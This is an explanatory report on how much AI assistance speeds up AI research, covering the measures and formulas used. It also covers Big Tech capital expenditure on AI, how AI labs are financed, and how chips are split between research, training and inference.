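# Investment in AI compute and training, and whether it is making AI research more efficient

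## What goes into AI progress, and what counts as a gain in research efficiency?

AI research and development (R&D) means building AI models that can do more, or do the same things at lower cost. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, lead this work. Their spending on computing power has grown several-fold within a few years, and they now use their own models in their research, mainly to write code. If the models help enough, money spent on AI also speeds up the research that improves AI. It is hard to tell how much this has happened from what people in the industry report, partly because phrases like "10% faster" or "four times as productive" can describe several different quantities.

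### The inputs

Better AI models come from compute, research labour, data and better methods. Researchers measure compute, or computing power, in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Research labour is the work of the people who think up ideas, write the code to test them and interpret the results. Data is the material a model learns from, and methods are the designs and training procedures that turn the other inputs into a working system. Data and methods are partly products of research, because people with enough compute can generate synthetic data and discover better procedures. Arguments about the pace of research are therefore mostly about labour and compute.

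Training compute is used in the run or runs that produce a given model. Inference compute is used to run the finished model, for customers or for the company's own staff. Research compute is all the compute a company uses to develop models, including final training runs but excluding compute used to serve customers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025.

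Final training runs are a small part of R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put them at 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. Final runs were also a minority of R&D compute spending at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax (22.6%) and Z.ai (12.3%).

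The compute used for final training runs and the compute used for research can move in opposite directions. OpenAI's GPT-5 took less compute in its final run than the earlier GPT-4.5. But Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop overall, because OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

### Efficient models and efficient researchers

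"Efficiency" has two meanings that people often confuse. One is software efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. If a new method lets a company train an equally good model with half the compute, software efficiency has doubled. Anthropic has sometimes called such methods "compute multipliers". In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) treats a model's overall capability, or "effective compute", as the product of these multipliers and training compute, so doubling software efficiency raises it as much as doubling training compute.

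Research efficiency is how much researchers achieve per hour or per dollar. It can stay flat while software efficiency improves quickly. A company that doubles both its research staff and its research compute will probably find better methods sooner, even though no researcher gets more done per hour. Research efficiency can also rise without software efficiency improving any faster, if each researcher gets twice as much done but the easy discoveries have already been made. Output per hour and output per dollar can also change by different amounts, because AI assistance requires inference compute that the company could have used for experiments.

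A pair of equations in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) helps to keep the two meanings separate. Capability depends on A × C, where A is software efficiency and C is training compute. A then grows according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the effort that goes into research, and β and λ are positive numbers. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. As A rises, the same effort buys a smaller percentage improvement. Economists describe this as ideas getting harder to find. Software efficiency is the level of A. A gain in research efficiency shows up in E, as more effective effort from the same people and chips.

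Software efficiency is also very hard to measure. Epoch AI warns that existing estimates rest on limited data and dubious statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of these assumptions could shift some estimates by close to a factor of ten. Most of the improvement may come from better data rather than new algorithms. Much of it may also come from a handful of changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. If so, part of the measured gain in software efficiency results from spending more on compute, and is weak evidence about whether researchers have become more productive.

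### From a faster task to faster research

Claims about research efficiency use at least four measures, and the reported gain usually shrinks from each measure to the next. To see why, suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week writing code and the other half on everything else, such as reading, planning experiments and discussing results. An AI model doubles the speed of the coding but doesn't speed up the rest.

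| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Task speed-up | How much less time a given task takes with AI than without it | 2x, for coding |
| Value uplift | How much more valuable a person's total work becomes with AI | 1.41x |
| Researcher uplift | The factor by which all researchers would have to work faster, without AI, to match what they achieve with it | 1.3x |
| Research speed-up | The factor by which AI assistance raises the pace of AI progress at a company, with compute taken into account | 1.16x |

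Task speed-up is the easiest of these to test, because an experimenter can fix the task and time it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It gave participants eight hours to make a training script run faster and randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models. People with the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. Because the pilot compared two AI models, it doesn't show how much faster either one makes people than working without AI.

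Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week coding, and AI doubles their coding speed. The old workload now takes 30 hours, a gain of 1.33x. If the researcher instead keeps coding for 20 hours and produces twice as much code, the new workload would have taken 60 hours without AI, a gain of 1.5x. METR (2026) worked through the same arithmetic for a software engineer's day and showed that value uplift, the increase in the value of the work produced, should fall between the two measures. Timing the old workload misses the benefit of moving time towards tasks that AI has sped up. Timing the new workload overstates the benefit because it counts all the work at the time it would have taken without AI, including work that nobody would have done at that speed. The true figure depends on how well extra code can substitute for other work. If the week's value is the square root of code times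 other work, the gain is √2, or 1.41x. This ordering assumes that people know how much AI speeds up each task and divide their time accordingly, which they may not.

Now suppose the AI also builds an interactive dashboard for the researcher's data in half an hour, a job that would take ten hours by hand. That is a 20x task speed-up on something the project barely needed. METR staff call this a "Cadillac task", one that a person does only because AI has made it quick. Someone estimating how long the week's work would have taken without AI will add ten hours for the dashboard, even though it adds little to the value of that work. In METR's early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median reported gain was 3x in speed but only 1.4x to 2x in value, depending on the wording of the question.

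Researcher uplift is the average gain across the whole research staff. In the example, colleagues who write less code gain less, and the average is assumed to be 1.3x. The average could instead be higher than the first person's gain if colleagues wrote more code. In METR's survey, people who used AI more also reported larger gains, so the average will often be lower if the first figure came from an enthusiastic AI user.

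Cotra compares 10x researcher uplift to every researcher living in a "time warp bubble" and getting ten days for each day that passes outside, with thinking, reading and typing all ten times faster. A company with ten times as many researchers would gain far less, because ten people do not get ten times as much done per hour as one. Specialists call the time-warp version "serial" uplift and the extra-staff version "parallel" uplift. Researcher uplift here always means serial uplift.

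In April 2026 Anthropic reported that staff put their productivity gain from a new model, Mythos Preview, at around 4x. Ryan Greenblatt complained in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that outsiders could not tell what the 4x referred to. It could be serial uplift, parallel uplift, or how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, which is the new-workload figure that dashboards inflate. The share of work that AI does is another separate measure, and AI doing 90% of the work is much less useful than a 10x serial uplift.

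Output counts need the same kind of conversion. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, calculated from this that if coding was half the job and AI helped with nothing else, researcher uplift would be 8^0.5, or about 2.8x. This still assumes that each new line of code is as useful as an old one, and that extra code can make up for some of the other work. If coding and other work were needed in fixed proportions, faster coding could at most double a researcher's output.

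### Adding compute

Researchers who work 1.3 times as fast do not thereby acquire 1.3 times as many chips. Their experiments still take as long to run, and more ideas now compete for the same machines. Greenblatt proposed a simple formula for the effect:

research speed-up = (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Both inputs are multiples of their starting level, so 1 means no change. Labour is the researcher uplift, and research compute is the compute available for experiments. The exponents are weights. A 1% increase in labour raises the pace of research by about 0.55%, and a 1% increase in compute raises it by about 0.45%. The exponents add up to one because Greenblatt assumes that if everyone worked X times faster and had X times the experiment compute, research would go X times faster at that moment. The formula multiplies the two inputs because each depends on the other. Tadepalli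 (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers can't test their ideas without compute, and chips are of little use until somebody thinks of an experiment to run on them.

With compute unchanged, a 10% gain in labour, which is what company leaders were reporting in 2025 and early 2026, speeds up research by about 5% (1.1^0.55). Doubling compute with labour unchanged speeds it up by about 37% (2^0.45). Doubling the pace of research through labour alone requires a researcher uplift of roughly 3.5x (2^(1/0.55)). The invented company's 1.3x uplift makes its research 1.16 times as fast.

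The weights are a judgement, not a measurement. Greenblatt considers 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, in either order, and the choice changes the results a great deal:

| Weights (labour / compute) | 10% more labour alone | Doubled compute alone | Researcher uplift needed for a 2x research speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 / 0.3 | +7% | +23% | 2.7x |
| 0.55 / 0.45 | +5% | +37% | 3.5x |
| 0.3 / 0.7 | +3% | +62% | 10x |

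Other writers choose different weights. Cotra treats labour and experiment compute as about equally important, so labour must rise by the square of the desired speed-up. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* counts only experiment compute, partly because this simplifies the model. Labour has a weight of zero in that model, so AI that just helped researchers work faster would not speed up research at all. Writers also dispute whether labour and compute can replace each other as freely as this kind of formula implies. Greenblatt trusts the formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold.

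Kwa estimates that compute has been tripling every year. Under the formula, that multiplies research input by about 1.6 each year (3^0.45), even without AI assistance. A company's research output could climb steeply from this growth alone. Research speed-up is meant to isolate what AI assistance adds, so it excludes growth in compute that would have happened anyway.

The formula also leaves out the progress companies make by training models with more compute. Greenblatt guesses that better methods account for about two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the other third. Faster researchers speed up only the progress from better methods, so a researcher uplift of 4x would make research about 2.15 times as fast but overall AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast. By the same adjustment, the 1.16x in the example becomes 1.10x.

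Some disagreements over what a "doubling" requires come from this last step. Kwa expects Anthropic to reach a 2x speed-up at a researcher uplift of around 3.5x, which is correct for research alone. Greenblatt estimates that doubling overall progress requires an uplift of about 5.3x. Cotra, who also considers overall progress, estimates 4x to 9x when the doubling begins and suggests perhaps 10x after several months, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Explicit definitions do not fully prevent such mismatches. In the pilot study for METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the organisers defined a "3X acceleration of progress" as faster growth in effective compute, but saw signs that some participants had understood it differently.

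## How much capital is going into AI, and where does it come from?

Most of the compute that AI companies use for research is in data centres that other companies build. Four American companies do much of that building: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta. Each publishes its capital expenditure, the money it spends on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, so their accounts are the best place to start.

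### Capital expenditure since 2023

The figures below are in billions of dollars. Those up to 2025 come from company filings, and the last column shows the forecasts the companies gave investors with their third-quarter results in October 2026. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its row sums the quarters of each calendar year.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
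| Amazon | 48 | 78 | 128 | about 220 |
| Microsoft | 41 | 76 | 118 | about 170 |
| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Total | about 150 | about 245 | about 410 | 720–740 |

If the companies spend what they forecast, the total will have grown almost fivefold in three years. Their planned spending for 2026 rose from about $650 billion in February to about $725 billion after first-quarter results. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the July forecasts at $720–745 billion and the October ones at $720–740 billion. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity to it, while Meta raised the bottom of its range by the same amount.

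The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and over $515 billion in the first nine months. To reach their forecasts, they need to spend $205–225 billion in the last quarter, about as much as in the record third quarter.

Guidance for 2027 is mostly qualitative so far. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies are likely to spend a combined $1 trillion, a rise of about 37%, which is less than half the percentage growth they forecast for 2026. Morgan Stanley forecast in September that cloud companies worldwide would spend $1.2 trillion.

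Some of the growth in investment reflects higher prices rather than more compute. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that about three-quarters of the company's third-quarter spending went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, and that this included higher memory and storage costs (陆, 2026, *微软最新财报出炉*).

### What the totals include and leave out

Not all of this money goes into AI. Amazon's $220 billion also covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in third-quarter spending, or about 65%. If that share held for the whole year, excluding Amazon's spending outside AWS would reduce the 2026 total by about $77 billion. Some of the remaining money would still pay for ordinary cloud computing. Alphabet, by contrast,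 told investors that the vast majority of its spending went on technical infrastructure to support AI.

Companies differ in how they count leases. A finance lease gives the lessee use of an asset for most of its useful life, and accountants treat it much like a purchase. Microsoft and Meta include finance leases in their capital expenditure, though Meta counts the payments as it makes them. Amazon's forecast covers only cash spending. That is probably why *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) gives $75.9 billion for Amazon's third quarter, while Fitzgerald, who adds finance leases, gets $78.7 billion.

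Ordinary rent doesn't count as capital expenditure, even when it pays for very large buildings. Meta owns 20% of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. Its partners are due to provide the other $33 billion or so, and Meta will start paying rent in 2028 and 2029. At the end of September, Alphabet had $152 billion in obligations, including leases that had not yet started, on top of $924 billion in future purchase commitments. The purchase commitments run over several years and cover energy and inventory as well as computing capacity, so they can't simply be added to annual spending.

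The four-company total also leaves out everyone else building AI infrastructure. Oracle planned to spend about $50 billion in its financial year to May 2026. SpaceX runs data centres and rents capacity to Anthropic. In China, Alibaba announced in early 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years. Several governments are also paying for data centres. Worldwide investment in AI infrastructure is therefore probably larger than the four companies' AI spending, but nobody publishes a consistently measured total.

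Adding up every company's announcements would greatly overstate investment in AI, because many of them cover the same spending. Suppose Anthropic signs a contract to rent $10 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, and Microsoft spends $6 billion of that on Nvidia chips. The contract, Microsoft's capital expenditure and Nvidia's sales overlap, and only $6 billion of chips has been bought. Anthropic had signed compute contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but its capital expenditure in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), because the companies it rents from buy most of the hardware. Anthropic now plans to buy some chips itself and install them in data centres that others operate.

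### A check against Nvidia's sales

Nvidia sells most of the specialised chips in these data centres, so its revenue is a partial check on the spending its customers report. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. About $108 billion of that (93%) came from data centres.

Alphabet spent about 65% of its technical infrastructure budget on servers and networking equipment, and about 75% of Microsoft's spending went to short-lived assets. If the four companies together spent 65% to 75% of their $210 billion this way, they bought $137 billion to $158 billion of equipment in the quarter. Nvidia's revenue of $108 billion is plausible by comparison. Its sales to many other customers raise its revenue relative to the four companies' purchases, but Google and Amazon also use chips of their own design, which lowers it.

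This check is rough, and Nvidia's quarter ends a month later than its customers' quarters. But sales at Nvidia, the main supplier, grew at a similar pace to capital expenditure, so the boom is unlikely to be mostly an accounting effect or mostly spending on warehouses. Nvidia's net income was $65.3 billion, more than half of its revenue. Much of what its customers record as investment is therefore Nvidia's profit, and a fall in Nvidia's prices could reduce AI spending without reducing the amount of compute anyone gets.

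### Comparison with earlier booms

Annual capital spending as a share of national output is a reasonable way to compare investment booms. US output will be roughly $32 trillion in 2026, so the four companies' forecast spending equals about 2.3% of it, up from about 1.3% in 2025. American telecommunications companies' capital spending peaked at around 1.2% of US output in 2000, shortly before a wave of bankruptcies in the industry. British spending on railway building peaked at around 7% of national output in 1847.

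By this measure, AI investment is nearly twice the size of the telecoms boom but a third the size of the British railway boom. The comparison is rough because it includes what the four companies spend outside the United States, which overstates AI investment as a share of US output, and leaves out Oracle, SpaceX and others, which understates it.

The assets also wear out at different speeds. A railway or a buried cable can be useful for decades, even if the investors who paid for it lose their money. Alphabet assumes its servers and networking equipment last six years and its data centres last between seven and forty. Buyers of AI chips therefore have to earn their money back much faster than Victorian railway companies did.

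### Where the money comes from

The four big builders have paid for most of their spending with cash from their existing businesses. Amazon (2026) reports that its operations generated $168.3 billion in cash in the year to September 2026, up 29%. The cash came from online shopping and advertising as well as from the cloud.

That cash no longer covers all of the spending. Free cash flow, the operating cash left after a company pays for its property and equipment, was minus $42.4 billion at Amazon over the same year, compared with plus $14.8 billion the year before. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter, partly because of a European fine and a bill for chips it plans to sell. Meta's was minus $2.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

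Microsoft still has positive free cash flow, and so do the four companies combined over a full year. But Fitzgerald's figure for their combined free cash flow fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. It dropped by $88 billion between the last two quarterly reports, and another drop of that size would make it negative.

A company in this position has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, and it plans to create a new class of non-voting shares in January 2027, partly to support future investment. Its shared data centre projects are another way to borrow, because the partners raise most of the money and Meta repays them through rent.

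OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to fund them, so they rely on investors and on revenue from AI. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a private funding round that closed in March 2026 and valued it at $852 billion. Its annualised revenue had passed $20 billion by the end of 2025. It is now expected to go public in 2027, according to Parekh (2026).

Anthropic's finances are better documented, because it had to publish a prospectus before selling shares to the public in November 2026. It had raised $65 billion privately in May. The public sale brought in $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received $91.6 billion and existing shareholders the rest, according to Anthropic (2026). SpaceX had raised less in June, $85.7 billion according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

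Anthropic has spent little of the money it has raised. It had raised $141 billion before its public offering and still had $131 billion on hand, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Customers' payments covered most of its costs. Its revenue reached $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

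Anthropic's future bills are much larger. By November it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with some running for up to two decades. The total equals about 13 years of its revenue at the third-quarter rate.

### Suppliers who finance their customers

Some investors in AI developers also sell to them. When Anthropic sold shares to the public, it sold a further $26 billion privately to Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and the chip manufacturer TSMC. Anthropic has committed to buy about $121 billion of cloud services from Google. Amazon and Nvidia, which both supply OpenAI, pledged up to $80 billion towards its 2026 funding.

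Critics call these arrangements circular. A supplier buys shares in a customer, the customer spends the money on the supplier's products, and the supplier reports higher sales. The sales are real, since somebody uses the chips, but they are weaker evidence of demand than they appear because the supplier funded some of the purchases itself. If the customer fails, the supplier loses both its investment and future sales to that customer.

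This matters more for OpenAI than for Anthropic. Suppliers pledged as much as two-thirds of OpenAI's round. They provided about 22% of the money Anthropic raised in November, and Anthropic has plenty of revenue from other customers. Both amounts are fairly small compared with a year of capital expenditure by the four big builders.

The investments can also inflate profits. Amazon raised the recorded value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to its quarterly report, as quoted in *Anthropic IPO Preview*. This was a paper gain, made after other investors paid a higher price for Anthropic's shares. Amazon can't spend it on data centres unless it sells the shares or borrows against them.

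### Does the revenue justify the spending?

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, argues that demand already exists, telling investors that customers take up new capacity almost as fast as Amazon installs it. AWS revenue grew 39% to $46 billion in the third quarter, its fastest growth in nearly five years. Jassy expects growth above 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and thinks AWS could bring in $1 trillion a year within five to ten years.

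Microsoft's numbers are similar, with revenue from Azure, its cloud platform, up 48% to $33.2 billion, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). Both companies also have signed contracts for services they have yet to deliver, worth $578 billion at AWS and $677 billion at Microsoft.

In January 2026, Microsoft disclosed that OpenAI alone accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion backlog of signed contracts. OpenAI can honour a contract of that size only if its revenue grows enormously or investors keep funding it. A good part of the cloud companies' evidence for future demand therefore depends on whether a few AI developers succeed, which makes it weaker than contracts with a wide range of profitable businesses would be.

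Profits are also hard to judge this early, because a data centre costs money before it earns any. In the third quarter, AWS invested $51.1 billion and made an operating profit of $17.8 billion, $6.4 billion more than a year earlier. The extra profit is small beside the investment, but it came mainly from capacity that AWS had built earlier, and much of the new spending has yet to produce any revenue.

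Depreciation, which spreads the cost of an asset over its useful life, gives a better idea of how much the builders need to earn. Suppose the four companies spend $730 billion in 2026 and divide it as Alphabet does, with 65% on equipment that lasts six years and 35% on buildings that last, say, 20 years on average. Depreciation on that one year of investment would be about $92 billion a year for the next six years, before electricity and staff costs. If they spend a trillion dollars in 2027 in the same proportions, that would add about $126 billion a year. For comparison, AWS's operating profit is running at about $71 billion a year.

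Companies of this size could afford these sums. Microsoft alone made $36.6 billion in net income in the third quarter. But spending this much requires AI revenue to keep growing quickly for several years, and a company that stopped investing tomorrow would still bear the cost into the 2030s.

Anthropic is the optimists' strongest example, because nearly all of its revenue comes from AI. Its revenue for each dollar spent on computing infrastructure rose from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to about $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, when it made an operating profit of $974 million.

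Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47% in the third quarter, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts, and on $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million. Growth of 47% in three months is still exceptionally fast, but the quarter showed that a shortage of cheap compute can quickly wipe out a profit.

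Long contracts protect Anthropic from that problem but leave it with fixed costs if its sales fall. Its first filing listed about $630 billion of infrastructure deals, and 70% of that amount is in deals it cannot cancel. Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave whenever they like. If a competitor released a better or cheaper model, Anthropic could lose sales within months and still owe payments on these deals for years.

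PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, calculated that to justify a $965 billion valuation, Anthropic would have to reach $345–450 billion of revenue in 2030 and keep a gross margin (the share of sales left after the direct costs of providing the service) of 40–50%. PitchBook put the margin at about 44% in the second quarter of 2026, already within that range. Anthropic's third-quarter sales amount to $68 billion a year, so they would have to grow five to seven times in about four years to reach the revenue target.

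Anthropic went public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. If the required revenue rises in proportion to the valuation, it becomes roughly $535–700 billion, or eight to ten times the present rate. Anthropic would reach that in about a year and a half at its third-quarter growth rate, but few companies sustain such rapid growth, and Anthropic's growth rate had just fallen by two-thirds.

Investors are also divided. Amazon's shares fell 7% after it reported results in October, despite the growth at AWS, while Microsoft's rose about 3%. Anthropic sold its shares above the range it had first proposed, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that they rose further on the first day of trading. But the $1.5 trillion valuation was below the $1.8–2 trillion that was expected three weeks earlier, according to Tully.

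Meta has the least direct route to a return because most of its revenue comes from advertising. Its sales rose 26% in the third quarter, but its AI product, Muse, is expensive to run. Meta expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and says this will make Muse profitable once it brings in revenue on a large scale. Meta's case to investors therefore depends on software and hardware improving much faster than they do in most industries.

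## How much of the money becomes training and research compute?

Cloud companies spend AI investment on land, buildings, power equipment and servers. Laboratories then divide the servers they use between their products and their research.

### From capital expenditure to working chips

A data centre that draws one gigawatt, about as much electricity as a million American homes, typically costs $38 billion up front and another $0.9 billion a year to run. Servers account for 60% of the total cost of owning it, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Chips are only part of the cost of a server. Epoch AI's estimates of chip purchases add up to about $196 billion worldwide in 2025. The four biggest builders alone had capital expenditure of about $410 billion that year, so less than half of their spending went on chips. Some of the rest went on upkeep and on capacity that will open later,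 as Axios noted in *AI's compute wars* (2026).

Chips also take time to go into operation after they are sold. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million of these were running if chips typically start one quarter after sale, or about 12 million if they take two quarters. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses the shorter delay as its reference case. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, needed about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year. But Nvidia sometimes records a sale before the cloud company receives the chips, which lengthens the delay between sale and operation.

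The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x per year since 2024. To calculate this, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many chips of each type the main designers sold, using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. It then converts these numbers into H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's 8-bit operations per second with the H100's. Google's TPU v7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

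Most of the resulting estimates have a 90% interval that spans a factor of about two. The figures for Nvidia are the most reliable because the company has disclosed the most, and those for Amazon's Trainium chips are the least reliable. The conversion relies on peak speeds from specification sheets, which real workloads don't reach. It also understates growth for some uses. Capacity to run AI agents, which depends on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic, grew 4.6x in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6x, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

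Growth was much faster in 2023, at roughly 6x, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100. There are signs that it has slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant. They could also reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, show up in its accounts.

Part of the growth comes from chips getting better for their price. Since 2023, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year, after inflation (90% interval 36% to 66%). Epoch AI estimated this by dividing the combined performance of all the chips sold each quarter by the money spent on them, then fitting a trend to the 12 quarters up to the end of 2025.

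Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The GB300, a Blackwell chip, offers about 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price. Google's TPU v6e appears to offer 5.9 times as much as the H100, but this overstates its advantage because Google designs the chip itself and pays its manufacturing partners close to cost, while the H100's price includes Nvidia's profit.

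If new computing power grows 2.5x per year and each dollar buys 1.49x as much as the year before, spending on chips must be growing about 1.7x per year (2.5 ÷ 1.49). The four big builders' capital expenditure has grown at a similar rate since 2023, as have chip purchases, which rose 1.6x from about $120 billion in 2024 to $196 billion in 2025.

A laboratory that rents its chips may get little of the gain in performance per dollar from better hardware, because the owner of the chips can keep that gain when compute is scarce. In early 2026, demand was so strong that the hourly rent for a given chip rose by about 30%.

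### Who uses the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware, so chip ownership is a poor guide to who has compute for research. Epoch AI has estimated how much compute, owned or rented, five leading laboratories used in December 2025. The figures cover research, training and inference, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Laboratory | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
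| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

OpenAI's figure is one of the firmer ones because the company has published its data centres' power capacity. That capacity tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Computing power roughly quadrupled each year because newer chips do more computation per watt.

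OpenAI's spending provides a rough check. It reportedly paid $16 billion for compute in 2025. If its capacity grew steadily over the year, it averaged about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. That works out to about $1.70 per H100-equivalent per hour, which is plausible given the going rate of about $2 an hour for an H100.

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies also use AI chips for other things. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but around half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Meta uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see on Instagram and Facebook.

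The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 38% of the world's working AI compute if 16 million H100-equivalents were running, and 51% if only 12 million were. Epoch AI concludes that the five laboratories together probably had less than half. It doesn't break down the rest, but likely users include smaller AI developers, companies that run freely downloadable models, and people working on images, biology, robotics and recommendation systems.

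OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest independent laboratories, are increasing their share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI's compute grew about 4x in 2025, and Anthropic's probably grew faster, while the world's stock tripled. Together they had about 18% of the working stock at the end of 2025, based on the 16 million figure. If both quadruple their compute in 2026 and the world's stock triples again, they will end the year with about 24%.

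Anthropic has been taking over capacity that other developers built for themselves. In May 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that xAI had built for its own models. The site has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by October Anthropic's deals with SpaceX, xAI's parent company, were worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Deals like this give a laboratory more research compute without anyone building more.

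### What the laboratories spend

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 alone it spent $9.86 billion, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. Epoch AI puts the growth at about 4x per year, compared with 3x for OpenAI.

Growth has been especially steep in 2026. Anthropic's bill rose from about $3.3 billion in the first quarter to $5.6 billion in the second and almost $10 billion in the third. It spent $18.8 billion in the first nine months of the year, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025.

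These figures probably overstate how much compute Anthropic gained in the third quarter, because about half of that quarter's bill was for the expensive short-term compute that caused its operating loss. Anthropic spent 76% more on compute than in the second quarter, but its compute use may have grown much less.

OpenAI spent roughly $7 billion on compute in 2024 and $16 billion in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. In both 2024 and 2025, Anthropic's cloud bill was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's. If Anthropic spends as much in the fourth quarter of 2026 as it did in the third, its total for the year will be about $29 billion, or nearly 60% of OpenAI's planned spending.

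### Experiments, final runs and customers

The most detailed breakdown for a leading laboratory is Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's spending in 2024. Press reports based on documents OpenAI had shown investors put training compute at $3 billion, inference at $1.8 billion and research compute at $1 billion. The research figure was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion and the total for R&D $5 billion.

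The documents dated from September 2024, so they included a forecast for the last quarter. The inference figure presumably left out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. If OpenAI was spreading its research costs over three years instead of two, R&D compute would come to $6 billion.

To find out how much of the $5 billion went on final runs, Epoch AI had to estimate what each released model cost to train. The most expensive was GPT-4.5, for which Epoch AI assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, a run of 90 to 165 days and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The run cost about $130 million if every assumption is at its lowest and about $1.2 billion if every assumption is at its highest. The true cost is unlikely to be near either extreme, but the range is wide because outsiders know little about even a famous model.

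For most other models, the researchers began with an estimate of the arithmetic involved and converted it into dollars. Denain and Wu give the formula they used for this:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

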